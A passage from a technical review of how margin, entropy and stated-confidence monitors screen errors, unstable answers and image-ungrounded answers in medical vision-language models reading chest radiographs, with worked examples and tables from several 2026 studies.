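3. Subtract them to get the margin, m = z(yes) − z(no).
4. Compare the size of the margin, |m|, with a threshold t chosen in advance.
5. Accept the answer if |m| is at least t. Otherwise flag it.

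The sign of the margin gives the model's answer, and its size measures the strength of the preference. Subtracting the raw scores gives the same number as log p(yes) − log p(no), because the denominator shared by the two probabilities cancels. A monitor can therefore compute the margin from log-probabilities alone. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses this second form to define the margin for general-purpose models.

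Suppose a model is asked whether a radiograph shows an effusion, and it scores "yes" at 14.2 and "no" at 12.0, a margin of 2.2. Counting only these two answers, p(yes) = 1/(1 + e^−2.2) = 0.90. The predictive entropy is −0.90 log 0.90 − 0.10 log 0.10, or about 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). An even split would give the maximum, 0.693 nats. A monitor that flags margins with an absolute value below 1.5 would accept this answer, while one with a threshold of 3 would flag it. A margin of −2.2 would mean a "no" with the same confidence, so each monitor would make the same decision as before.

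### Why margin, top probability and entropy are one monitor

Some papers describe these monitors as reading the margin, and others as reading the probability of the chosen answer or the entropy. When there are two answers and the monitor rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, all three measures rank the cases in the same order.

Write p for the rescaled p(yes), so that p = 1/(1 + e^−m). The probability of the chosen answer is the larger of p and 1 − p, which equals 1/(1 + e^−|m|). This rises whenever |m| rises. For the entropy H, differentiating with respect to the margin gives

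dH/dm = −m · p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, entropy falls as the margin m moves away from zero in either direction. It takes the same value at m and −m. Sorting cases from largest |m| to smallest therefore gives the same order as sorting them from lowest entropy to highest.

Each threshold on one measure has an exact counterpart on the others. Accepting answers with |m| of at least 2.2 is the same as accepting those with a top probability of at least 0.90, or an entropy of at most 0.325 nats. The three measures also have identical AUROCs, so a comparison of them on yes-or-no questions compares one monitor with itself. (Rounding can produce small differences. Software may store the probabilities of several very confident answers as exactly 1, which creates ties that the margins don't have.)

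### What temperature scaling changes

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its confidence implies, for example nine times in ten when it is 90% confident. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

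Temperature scaling is meant to reduce this error. It divides all the model's scores by one number, T, fitted on cases with known answers. A margin of 2.2 becomes 1.1 when T is 2, which lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75. But dividing every margin by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the monitor flags the same answers as before if its threshold is adjusted to match.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, measured the effect of temperature scaling on a fine-tuned MedGemma that answered yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Scaling cut the ECE from 11.1% to 3.6%. With errors kept to 5%, the monitor could accept 88.5% of answers before scaling and 86.7% after. That small difference must come from the test set, because they used 129 of the 861 questions to fit the temperature and scored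 the scaled version on only the other 732.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found the same pattern with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from confidence to the chance of being correct. They applied it to the confidence that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters stated in words. On closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, average ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.038, but each model's AUROC for detecting errors did not change.

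Good calibration is worth having if a clinician will see the model's confidence, but it isn't evidence of a good monitor. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

### Several options, free text and missing probability

With three or more options, the measures can disagree. Here are two invented answers to a three-option question:

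| | Probabilities of the options | Margin over the runner-up | Entropy (nats) | Top probability after scaling with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Answer B | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.42 |

Answer B has the larger margin and the higher top probability, but answer A has the lower entropy because the model gives its third option almost no probability. Temperature scaling also reverses the order of the top probabilities, which cannot happen with only two options. The right measure depends on which errors the clinic most wants to avoid. If A's two leading options are a cyst and a tumour, a monitor should flag A, and the margin would do so most reliably.

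Confidence is even harder to measure in free text. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so length alone lowers it. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and thirty give 0.21. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but then the word that matters, such as the "no" in "no pneumothorax", counts no more than "the". Equivalent phrasings also split the probability, so a model may give neither "clear lungs" nor "no focal consolidation" a high probability even if it consistently reports that the lungs are clear. Byun and colleagues handled this by generating 20 answers and grouping those with the same meaning, but this loses the advantage of needing only one run.

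Even on a yes-or-no question, these measures can mislead if the model was unlikely to answer "yes" or "no". Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.0009 and "no" 0.0001, with the rest on words that would begin a longer explanation. The margin is again 2.2 and the rescaled p(yes) 0.90, although the two words together have only 0.1% of the probability.

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, recorded this total for three models asked whether 624 children's chest radiographs showed pneumonia. CheXOne-3B put nearly all its probability on the two words, while NV-Reason-CXR-3B put very little on them. Farina and colleagues therefore use the margin of a model like NV-Reason to rank cases and do not claim it is a calibrated confidence. Even the ranking may have been poor. With a cut-off chosen on separate images, NV-Reason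 had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and the share of "yes" answers that are right) of 0.769, the same score a model would get on this test set by always answering "yes". A sensible monitor would check the total first and, if it is small, flag the answer or wait for the model to finish its explanation.

In the same experiment, MedGemma's F1 score was 0.58 when any p(yes) above 0.5 counted as "yes", and 0.89 with a cut-off chosen on 100 other radiographs. For that prompt, the margin c that best separated sick from healthy children was therefore some way from zero. A monitor that measures distance from zero will accept some cases close to c. Measuring |m − c| instead would correct this, but only if the clinic also uses c to decide between "yes" and "no".

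### Choosing a threshold

To choose t, a hospital needs a set of cases with known answers. It accepts the model's answers one at a time, from the largest margin |m| to the smallest, and after each one records the coverage and the error rate among the accepted answers. Plotting error rate against coverage gives an error–coverage curve. The hospital then sets the highest error rate it will tolerate, finds the greatest coverage at which the error rate is within that limit, and uses the margin at that point as t.

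Sadanandan and Behzadan's main experiment supplies a real curve. They took the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma and trained small add-on weight matrices, known as LoRA adapters, in five of its 34 layers. The training set was 2,000 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest radiographs from a hospital in Boston, and the training rewarded both correct answers and consistent answers under rewording. They then tested the model on 861 questions about PadChest radiographs, each with about five rewordings. The table gives Sadanandan and Behzadan's results at four points:

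| Coverage | Accepted answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that flipped under rewording | Flags per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.6% | 12.1% | 0 |
| 88.5% | 5% | not reported | 115 |
| 80% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 200 |
| 21% (held-out half) | 0.6% | 1.6% | 790 |

These rates imply 74 wrong answers in the full set and 23 among the 689 accepted at 80% coverage. The monitor flagged the other 172 answers, 51 of which were wrong, so it caught 69% of the errors, and 70% of its flags were false alarms. As the threshold rises, additional flags catch fewer errors. The first 99 flags, which bring coverage down to 88.5%, catch about 36 errors, and the next 73 catch about 15. Getting the error rate among accepted answers below 1% meant flagging nearly four in five answers, a setting Sadanandan and Behzadan do not recommend for practical use.

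A curve based on a few hundred cases is also uncertain. With 23 errors in 689 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 2.2% to 5.0%. A threshold chosen because it looked best on one set of cases will also tend to do slightly worse on the next. To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the threshold on a random half of the PadChest questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. The last row of the table shows the results. The threshold still worked on the other half, but both halves came from the same collection. Sadanandan and Behzadan advise each hospital to set its own threshold on its own cases.

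The same procedure would work for ungrounded answers, using labels from image swaps, but the resulting curve might not resemble this one.

### Margins and answers that flip

The study's main purpose was to test whether one score could catch both errors and answers that flip when someone rewords the question. Answers with margins close to zero were expected to flip more often, because rewording moves the margin a little and a small change is more likely to take it across zero.

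For 114 of the 861 questions (13.2%), at least one rewording changed the answer. Entropy separated these questions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.823 (95% interval 0.778 to 0.864). On 196 questions from MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was 0.821, though some of those images had also appeared in training.

Some rewordings should change the answer, as when "Is there an effusion?" becomes "Can you rule out an effusion?" After excluding these and other negated versions, Sadanandan and Behzadan counted 104 flipped answers and got an AUROC of 0.826, so the result did not depend on faulty rewordings.

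They also tested whether more computation would help. Running the model ten times with random parts of the adapter switched off gave an AUROC of 0.856 for detecting errors, compared with 0.862 for a single run. Averaging five separately trained adapters gave only 0.751. Neither result is strong evidence against using more computation, however. Switching off parts of the adapter affected so little of the model that the ten outputs barely differed, and the five adapters ranged in accuracy from 52% to 92% on PadChest, so the average included some very poor ones. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, where every adapter was reasonably accurate, the average beat the single run.

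The main result in the table comes from an adapter that was 91.4% accurate, near the top of that range, and a hospital that repeated the training could end up with a much less accurate one. The AUROC for flips was similar across all five adapters (mean 0.828, standard deviation 0.021). But the fall in errors from 8.6% to 3.3% is for this adapter only, and a less accurate one would start from a much higher error rate.

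Another version, with adapters in all 34 layers, shows that the monitor can work at one hospital and fail at a second. An error–coverage curve is often summarized by its average height, which equals the overall error rate when answers are flagged at random. On MIMIC-CXR, this version got 15.8% of questions wrong and its curve had an average height of 6.5%, so its margins were informative. On PadChest, it got 33.8% wrong and the average height was 36.2%, so its margins were no better than random flagging. This result gets little attention in the paper, but it is the best reason there for testing a monitor at each site before switching it on.

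Margins also predicted flips in a different model, LLaVA-RAD-7B, with an AUROC of 0.83 on PadChest after fine-tuning. The AUROC was higher before fine-tuning, at 0.95, but that version answered "yes" to 89.6% of the questions. It rarely changed its answer, and the few answers it did change were its least confident, so they were easy to pick out. Sadanandan and Behzadan rightly discount the 0.95, because a monitor can have a high AUROC even when the model it monitors is clinically useless.

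Sadanandan and Behzadan did not remove or swap any images in the entropy study, so it measures errors and instability but does not test grounding. Their separate image-removal experiments with MedGemma also used 861 PadChest questions, but the two sets of results can't simply be combined, because untrained MedGemma was 42% accurate with the radiographs in those experiments and 78.7% accurate in the entropy study. Image preparation is one possible reason for the difference. PadChest stores its images in a 16-bit format, and for the entropy study they rescaled the brightness of each image before converting it to the 8-bit format that the model expects.

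### When the probabilities are hidden

A hospital that runs an open model such as MedGemma can read the model's probabilities. User reports suggest that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that both versions return log-probabilities if the user turns reasoning off, but not if the user also requests the answer in fixed fields, the format clinical software would normally need.

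Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to obtain log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For newer models, a user in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports getting none, and *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes the feature disappearing overnight. These forum posts are weak evidence about current policy because suppliers can remove or restore a feature suddenly, which is also a risk for any monitor that depends on log-probabilities.

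The remaining option is to prompt the model for a confidence score, usually from 0 to 100, which the monitor compares with a threshold. The model generates this score as text, like the rest of its reply, so it may not match the probability the model gave its answer.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested this on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website. These are the results for each model's first reply, from Han and colleagues:

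| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for detecting errors (95% interval) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.719 (0.613–0.826) | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.706 (0.602–0.810) | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.597 (0.491–0.703) | 0.468 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.532 (0.439–0.625) | 0.208 |

The most accurate model had the least informative confidence, so a hospital can't assume that a more accurate model's confidence will be a better guide to its errors. With only 94 cases, the intervals are too wide to rank the top two models. Still, stated confidence clearly carried some information for GPT-5 and Claude. Averaging it over 20 replies lowered their AUROCs to 0.659 and 0.636, which suggests that some of their advantage on the first reply was luck.

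Older models did worse. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of wrist fractures in children, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. A threshold on such a score is useless because it either accepts or flags almost every image. GPT-4o used more of the scale, but its average confidence was higher when it was wrong (65.4) than when it was right (56.1).

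Open models show the same overconfidence, and it gets worse as the questions get harder. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, asked MedGemma-4B to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 on three medical benchmarks. Its accuracy was 70.5% on the easiest, 45.5% on the next and 23.8% on the hardest. The ECE rose from 0.146 to 0.445 to 0.656, which is consistent with a stated confidence of 85% to 90% on all three. The AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.628 to chance.

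Training can improve these figures, at least on questions similar to the training set. Senoglu and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma on 4,000 questions from the easiest benchmark, each paired with its real image and a black one. The training penalised the model unless its confidence dropped by as much as its accuracy when the black image replaced the real one. On new questions from the same benchmark, AUROC rose to 0.926, and removing this penalty and a similar one for altered answer options lowered it by about a fifth. On the other two benchmarks, the trained model reached only 0.640 and 0.514. A hospital whose questions differ from the training set would probably see results closer to those last two figures.

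Changing the prompt is easier than training but less effective. Byun and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that warned of penalties for confident mistakes, and none reliably improved calibration. On closed questions, the stated confidence of three models had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. Where the probabilities are available, the margin seems to be the better signal. When Byun and colleagues combined each model's confidence with a second signal, the margin improved AUROC on these questions more than a test with slightly altered images did. The difference was 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B.

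These AUROCs all measure error detection. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) also measured whether stated confidence responds to the image. They replaced each image with a real one that called for a different answer to the same question, and kept the cases where the swap turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They calculated how often the model's stated confidence was higher with the original image, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 therefore means no response to the swap.

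One version of Qwen3-VL-2B was trained with rewards for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Its stated confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822, but only 0.533 on the swaps. MedGemma-1.5-4B, trained the same way, scored 0.771 and 0.527. A model could produce this pattern by learning which kinds of question it usually gets right and stating high confidence on those regardless of the scan. A monitor that relies on stated confidence would then catch many wrong answers but give almost no warning when the scan no longer supports the answer.

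## Why confident answers escape these monitors

A model can be confident because the scan strongly supports an answer, because the wording of the question suggests one, or for both reasons. The margin combines these influences in a single number. A monitor that runs the model once gets only that number, so it can't measure how much of the confidence came from the scan.

### The margin as a sum

Let m(x, q) be the margin for question q with image x, and m(∅, q) the margin from a text-only pass. Then

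m(x, q) = m(∅, q) + Δ(x, q)

The last term, Δ(x, q), is the image contribution, which is the margin when the model also receives the image minus the text-only margin. The equation therefore holds by definition and doesn't assume that the model works by adding up evidence.

A margin of 3 between "yes" and "no" could be 3 + 0, 0 + 3 or −2 + 5, where the first number is the question's contribution and the second is the image's. In the first case, the image made no difference. In the second, all the confidence came from the image, and in the third, the image overturned the answer that the question had suggested. A margin monitor treats all three cases alike, wherever its threshold is set. Entropy, top probability and temperature scaling don't help, because they leave the confidence ranking of yes-or-no answers unchanged. The problem affects any monitor that reads only the "yes" and "no" probabilities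 from one run. A monitor that inspects the model's internal activations might avoid it.

The average margin over other patients' scans would often measure what the question contributes better than the text-only pass does, because closely related models can give opposite answers when they have no image. Changing the baseline changes the two parts, but the monitor still receives the same sum.

### Two answers with the same probability

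Two PadChest cases from the image-removal study by Sadanandan and Behzadan illustrate the problem. Both come from the MedGemma version with adapters in five layers, and the margins below are calculated from the published probabilities.

| Question | p(yes) with image | p(yes) without image | Margin with image | Text-only margin | Image contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrates | 0.07 | 0.79 | −2.59 | +1.32 | −3.91 |
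| Any acute abnormality | 0.07 | 0.18 | −2.59 | −1.52 | −1.07 |

The model answered "no" to both questions with 93% confidence. For infiltrates, the radiograph reversed the answer and multiplied the odds of "no" by 50. For acute abnormality, the text-only answer was already "no", and the radiograph multiplied the odds by only 2.9. Any threshold on the margin accepts both answers or flags both. (The published probabilities have two decimals, so the exact margins may differ slightly, but a threshold that fell between them would separate the cases by luck.)

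Only the answer about infiltrates depended on the image, and it was wrong. A monitor that accepted only image-dependent answers would have released this error and withheld the correct "no" about acute abnormality. The two answers therefore show that the margin can't identify ungrounded answers, but they don't suggest that grounded answers are more often right.

Two of the same model's answers about a feeding tube make the threshold look worse. One was the hesitant, ungrounded "no", with p(yes) at 0.38. The other was a correct "yes", with p(yes) at 0.82, which became "no" without the image. A monitor with a 90% confidence threshold would flag both feeding-tube answers and accept both answers in the table. Flagging the "no" would be useful because it was both ungrounded and wrong, but flagging the "yes" would withhold the only one of the four answers that was both correct and dependent on the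 image.

### What a threshold removes first

The sum also explains why a threshold tends to remove the answers that the image changed. To change an answer, the image contribution has to cancel the text-only margin before it can build up a margin on the other side. If the text-only margin is 2 and the image contributes −3, only 1 is left. If the image contributes +3, the margin is 5. Here are four invented answers to a question with a text-only margin of +2:

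| Image contribution | Margin with image | Answer | Confidence | Decision at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | +5.0 | Yes | 99.3% | Accept |
| +0.5 | +2.5 | Yes | 92.4% | Accept |
| −0.5 | +1.5 | Yes | 81.8% | Flag |
| −3.0 | −1.0 | No | 73.1% | Flag |

The monitor accepts an answer that the image hardly affected (92.4%) and flags the only one that the image reversed (73.1%). It also accepts the 99.3% answer, where the image contributed as much as it did to the reversed answer but agreed with the text. The monitor therefore removes image-dependent answers only when the scan contradicts what the question suggests, which is when looking at the scan matters most. An example is a patient whose heart is normal although the question implies that it is enlarged.

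If the image contribution were −6 instead, the margin would be −4, and the monitor would accept the answer. How often each case occurs depends on the model and the questions it is asked, so it has to be measured.

### Four groups of answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan measured it by combining the image-removal test with a test of consistency, which an answer passes if every rewording of the question produces it again. Together, the tests give four groups:

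| | Changes without the image | Stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same under every rewording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Changes under at least one rewording | Fragile | Worst |

The tests covered five configurations of two models. Three were versions of MedGemma-4B: as released, with adapters in five layers, and with adapters in all 34. The other two were LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, as released and with adapters. The adapter training penalised differences between the yes-or-no probabilities for a question and its rewordings, always with the image present. A model could reduce this penalty either by reading the scan the same way each time or by ignoring it, and the penalty did not distinguish between the two.

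Besides the 861 PadChest questions, they used 98 from MIMIC-CXR, split about evenly between "yes" and "no" answers. LLaVA-Rad produced usable answers to 732 of the PadChest questions and 78 of the MIMIC-CXR questions. Each flip rate in this table is the sum of the Fragile and Worst shares.

| Configuration | Dataset | Flip rate | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
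| MedGemma, as released | MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| | PadChest | 81.7% | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% |
| MedGemma, five layers | MIMIC-CXR | 20.4% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| | PadChest | 43.6% | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% |
| MedGemma, all layers | MIMIC-CXR | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% |
| | PadChest | 23.8% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, as released | MIMIC-CXR | 30.8% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% |
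| | PadChest | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, with adapters | MIMIC-CXR | 21.8% | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% |
| | PadChest | 25.4% | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% |

LLaVA-Rad as released is the most alarming case. On PadChest it was 82.6% accurate, its confidence was high, and its answers almost never changed when questions were reworded. A hospital that checked accuracy, consistency and confidence would have preferred it to the other four configurations. But 98.5% of its answers stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the radiograph was removed.

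In MedGemma, each step of training for consistency lowered the flip rate and raised the Dangerous share on both datasets. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that models can become consistent most easily by learning from the text. LLaVA-Rad doesn't fit this explanation on PadChest, where training raised the flip rate from 1.5% to 25.4% and reduced the Dangerous share from 98.5% to 44.7%. Across all ten combinations of configuration and dataset, the correlation between flip rate and Dangerous share was −0.89.

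Sadanandan and Behzadan also pooled all five configurations on PadChest and found that Dangerous answers had lower average entropy than Fragile ones. They conclude that a confidence threshold would filter out the Fragile answers, which depend on the image, and let the Dangerous ones through. This pattern would be expected from the sum when the text-only margins are large.

### Which of these figures hold up

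An answer labelled Dangerous may still be grounded in the image, because even a model that read every image perfectly would receive that label whenever the text-only answer was right. The share of Dangerous answers is therefore evidence against a model only if it exceeds the text-only accuracy.

The published accuracies for each group make this check possible on PadChest. The last column shows the text-only accuracy calculated from them, which is also the share of a perfect reader's answers that would be classed as Dangerous.

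| Configuration on PadChest | Ideal accuracy | Fragile accuracy | Dangerous accuracy | Worst accuracy | Dangerous share | Perfect reader's Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, as released | 6.2% | 0.2% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 9.1% | 98.0% |
| MedGemma, five layers | 26.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 96.1% | 53.8% | 98.3% |
| MedGemma, all layers | 1.5% | 5.8% | 54.7% | 43.1% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
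| LLaVA-Rad, as released | none | 100% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 98.5% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad, with adapters | 0.0% | 7.9% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 44.7% | 96.0% |

Only the 98.5% for LLaVA-Rad as released exceeds its benchmark, and it also exceeds the 81% that a perfect reader would show if the text-only answer were always "yes". Without radiographs, the model was wrong on 132 of 732 questions, and with them it corrected 5 of those errors. The objection doesn't explain this figure, although the figure is consistent with the model either ignoring the radiographs or trying and failing to read them.

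The Dangerous shares of the other four configurations are no higher than a perfect reader's, so they aren't evidence that those models ignored the image. The all-layer MedGemma is a partial exception because, if inconsistent answers count as well, it kept 78.5% of its answers without the image, against 61.8% for a perfect reader. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with a Dangerous share above 50%, but this would also flag a perfect reader on all five PadChest rows.

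The accuracy gap between the groups isn't good evidence about image use either, because it mostly reflects how accurate the text-only answers were. But in the four configurations other than released LLaVA-Rad, adding the radiograph corrected at most 7 wrong text-only answers and made between 180 and 486 right ones wrong. Models that read the images even moderately well would not do this. One possible cause is poor image preparation, which may also explain released MedGemma's low accuracy in this study. If so, the confident mistake about infiltrates may be weak evidence of how the model handles a properly prepared scan. The two-case example doesn't depend on image preparation, because it needs only two answers with equal margins and different text-only margins.

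Poor image preparation might also have contributed to LLaVA-Rad's 98.5%. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked that the images reached the model by measuring the KL divergence (how far two probability distributions differ) between its outputs with and without them. The average was 0.26 nats, and only 0.5% of cases were below 0.01. The radiographs therefore changed the probabilities, but rarely enough to reverse the answer. This check can't establish that the images were readable. The 65.4% on MIMIC-CXR is so much lower that it doesn't rule out a problem specific to PadChest, although they argue that it does.

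They also defend the PadChest figures by noting that the Dangerous share was high even where the correct answer was "no". For the five-layer MedGemma, it was 76% on those questions and 49% where the answer was "yes". This is not strong evidence, because the model did not always answer "yes" without an image. Its text-only answers were 98.3% accurate on a set where 19% of the correct answers are "no", so it must have answered "no" to most of those questions from the wording. A perfect reader of the images would therefore give the same answer on nearly all of them.

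The MIMIC-CXR answers are balanced, but there are too few cases to conclude much. If the text-only answers were no better than chance, a perfect reader would have a Dangerous share of about 50%. The all-layer MedGemma had 78.6% (95% interval 69% to 86%) and LLaVA-Rad as released had 65.4% (54% to 75%), so both intervals are above 50%. The five-layer MedGemma (58.2%) and the trained LLaVA-Rad (56.4%) can't be distinguished from 50%, and released MedGemma was well below it. Answers that are balanced overall may also be unbalanced for individual findings. If cardiomegaly was usually present and fracture usually absent, the text-only answers could beat chance, which would raise the benchmark above 50%.

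The correlation of −0.89 is partly arithmetic. Dangerous answers are by definition consistent, so a configuration with a flip rate of 81.7% can't have a Dangerous share above 18.3%. A fairer comparison uses every answer that stayed the same without the image, whether consistent or not, because that share can take any value at any flip rate. Calculated from the published counts, its correlation with the flip rate is still about −0.8, but it weakens to about −0.5 without two extreme points, released MedGemma and released LLaVA-Rad on PadChest. Eight points from two model families are too few to conclude much. Some relationship would be expected, since a large text-only margin makes an answer less likely to change when the question is reworded or the image is removed.

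Two problems weaken the entropy result. First, released LLaVA-Rad supplies 721 of the 2,112 Dangerous answers but only 5 of the 727 Fragile ones, while released MedGemma supplies 78 Dangerous answers and 412 Fragile ones. A general difference in confidence between these two models could therefore produce the whole result, even if confidence were unrelated to image use within either model. Second, Fragile answers are inconsistent by definition, and inconsistent answers tend to have small margins anyway. Comparing Dangerous answers with Ideal ones within one model would remove both problems.

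Two more checks give the groups some support. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each image with five random ones, and 78% to 97% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of Ideal answers. They didn't match the replacements by label, so a model that reads images well would also have kept some of its answers. When they used a black image, 97% to 100% of Dangerous answers stayed the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on leaving the image out of the prompt, but a model that reads images perfectly could still keep its answer with a black image, just as it could with no image.

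### Confidence in the radiograph audit

The audit by Lotfinia and colleagues tests the same idea with a different label. It includes a model, MedGemma-27B, that received only the question, so its whole margin came from the text. Its correct answers on questions about findings that were present had an average confidence of 92.6%, and its wrong answers across the whole question set averaged 90.2%. A monitor could not detect from these confidence values that the model had never received a radiograph.

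Lotfinia and colleagues calculated confidence from the model's first output token. Among the five most likely tokens, they separately added up the probabilities of the variants of "yes" and "no", rescaled the two totals to sum to 1, and used the total for the model's answer. This is the top-probability version of a margin monitor, not a confidence level the model states in words. For the image-only classifier, they used its output probability. DeepSeek-R1-7B has no confidence value because its first token begins a chain of reasoning.

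In the masking test, a correct answer counted as grounded if it changed when the region a radiologist had marked was covered, and as ungrounded if it didn't. The table gives the average confidence on the original radiograph, with the number of answers in brackets.

| System | Correct, changed under the mask | Correct, unchanged under the mask | Wrong, whole question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% (105) | 99.7% (247) | 94.0% (777) |
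| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% (125) | 99.7% (248) | 94.0% (1,065) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% (57) | 93.5% (268) | 87.1% (892) |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 68.7% (27) | 91.2% (403) | 80.7% (515) |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 64.5% (10) | 70.3% (15) | 83.0% (1,361) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | none | 99.0% (447) | 98.0% (1,309) |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | none | 92.6% (415) | 90.2% (1,027) |

In all four systems that use the image, the answers that changed had lower average confidence than those that didn't. Lotfinia and colleagues report this without a statistical test. Based on the published spreads, each difference is more than three standard errors, although this calculation treats several questions about the same radiograph as independent. Mistral's 25 answers are too few to be informative.

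A monitor that flags low confidence would tend to flag grounded answers first, so its AUROC for detecting ungrounded answers would probably be below 0.5. Qwen3-VL-32B's grounded correct answers even had lower average confidence than its wrong ones. Of all the systems, LLaVA-Med-7B, which answers "yes" to everything, had the highest average confidence on its wrong answers. Its confidence varied so little that almost any usable threshold would accept nearly all of its answers.

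This reverses an earlier result from the same audit. In the abstract of the June 2026 version, Lotfinia and colleagues wrote that confidence flags ungrounded answers only in models that use the image. They reported that Gemma-4-26B's confidence averaged 97.5% for grounded correct answers and 45.6% for ungrounded ones. GPT-5, which the current version omits, averaged 100% and 48.6%.

Two features of the June analysis seem to explain the gap. First, its formula gives the probability of "yes", apparently even when the model answers "no", so a confident "no" would count as low confidence. An average confidence of 45.6% is hard to explain otherwise, because a model that picks the likelier of two answers is at least 50% confident in its choice. Second, GPT-5's interface returned no probabilities for "no" answers. Its average of 48.6%, with a standard deviation of 50.0 points, is what a mixture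 of zeros and 100s would produce.

The groups also weren't comparable. The grounded answers all came from questions where the finding was present, so they were all "yes". For Gemma-4-26B, the ungrounded group had 1,580 answers, but the researchers had masked the image for only 247 of them. The rest had no box to cover and included many correct "no" answers. The current version compares only masked answers and uses the probability of the answer the model gave. For Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, the grounded averages are identical in both versions, so the reversal came entirely from the ungrounded group. The June claim should no longer be cited as support for confidence monitors.

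The current result is also biased, because any label based on whether the answer changes, including the removal label, will pick out less confident answers as grounded. Suppose covering the finding lowers the margin by 4 in two answers. One starts at 3, falls to −1 and changes to "no", so it counts as grounded. The other starts at 6, falls to 2 and stays "yes", so it counts as ungrounded even though the region mattered just as much. The audit therefore can't establish that using the image makes a model less confident. To test that, researchers would have to compare the original margin with the size of the drop.

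### When a margin monitor could still help

Margins can still be used to catch errors and unstable answers, which they did fairly well on some datasets. Using them to detect ungrounded answers requires extra conditions, the simplest of which is that the question itself suggests no answer. If m(∅, q), the margin from the question alone, is close to zero, the full margin is almost entirely the image contribution, and high confidence must have come from the image.

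A hospital can check this in advance by measuring the text-only margin once for each question on a fixed list, since the margin depends on the question and not on the patient. It could then use the margin monitor for questions whose text-only margin is near zero and find another check for the rest. A model may behave oddly without an image, so it would be wise to compare each text-only margin with the average margin for the same question over a varied set of scans.

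Even a large text-only margin helps show that the image influenced an answer, provided the model answers against it. For infiltrates, the text-only margin was +1.32, which favors "yes". The model answered "no" with a margin of −2.59, so the image must have shifted the margin by −3.91. Subtracting a stored text-only margin from each new margin gives the image contribution without a second model run for each patient. An answer that agrees with the text is harder to judge. A contribution near zero suggests that the image made little difference to the probabilities, but a model without an image may behave so unusually that the comparison is misleading.

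Storing the text-only margin works only if the prompt stays the same. If the prompt includes the patient's age, symptoms or earlier report, the margin differs for each patient. Such text can also dominate the answer, as Restrepo and colleagues found with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the stored value would fail in the cases where the clinic most needs it.

Without a text-only margin, a threshold can still catch low-confidence ungrounded answers, such as the wrong "no" about the feeding tube. How many it catches depends on the model. Training with black images, as Senoglu and colleagues did with MedGemma, might increase the number, but a hospital would need labels from image swaps to find out.

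A large image contribution also doesn't mean that the model read the scan correctly, as the wrong answer about infiltrates shows. A margin monitor that met all of these conditions could show that the image had influenced the answer, but a clinician would still have to check whether the finding was there.

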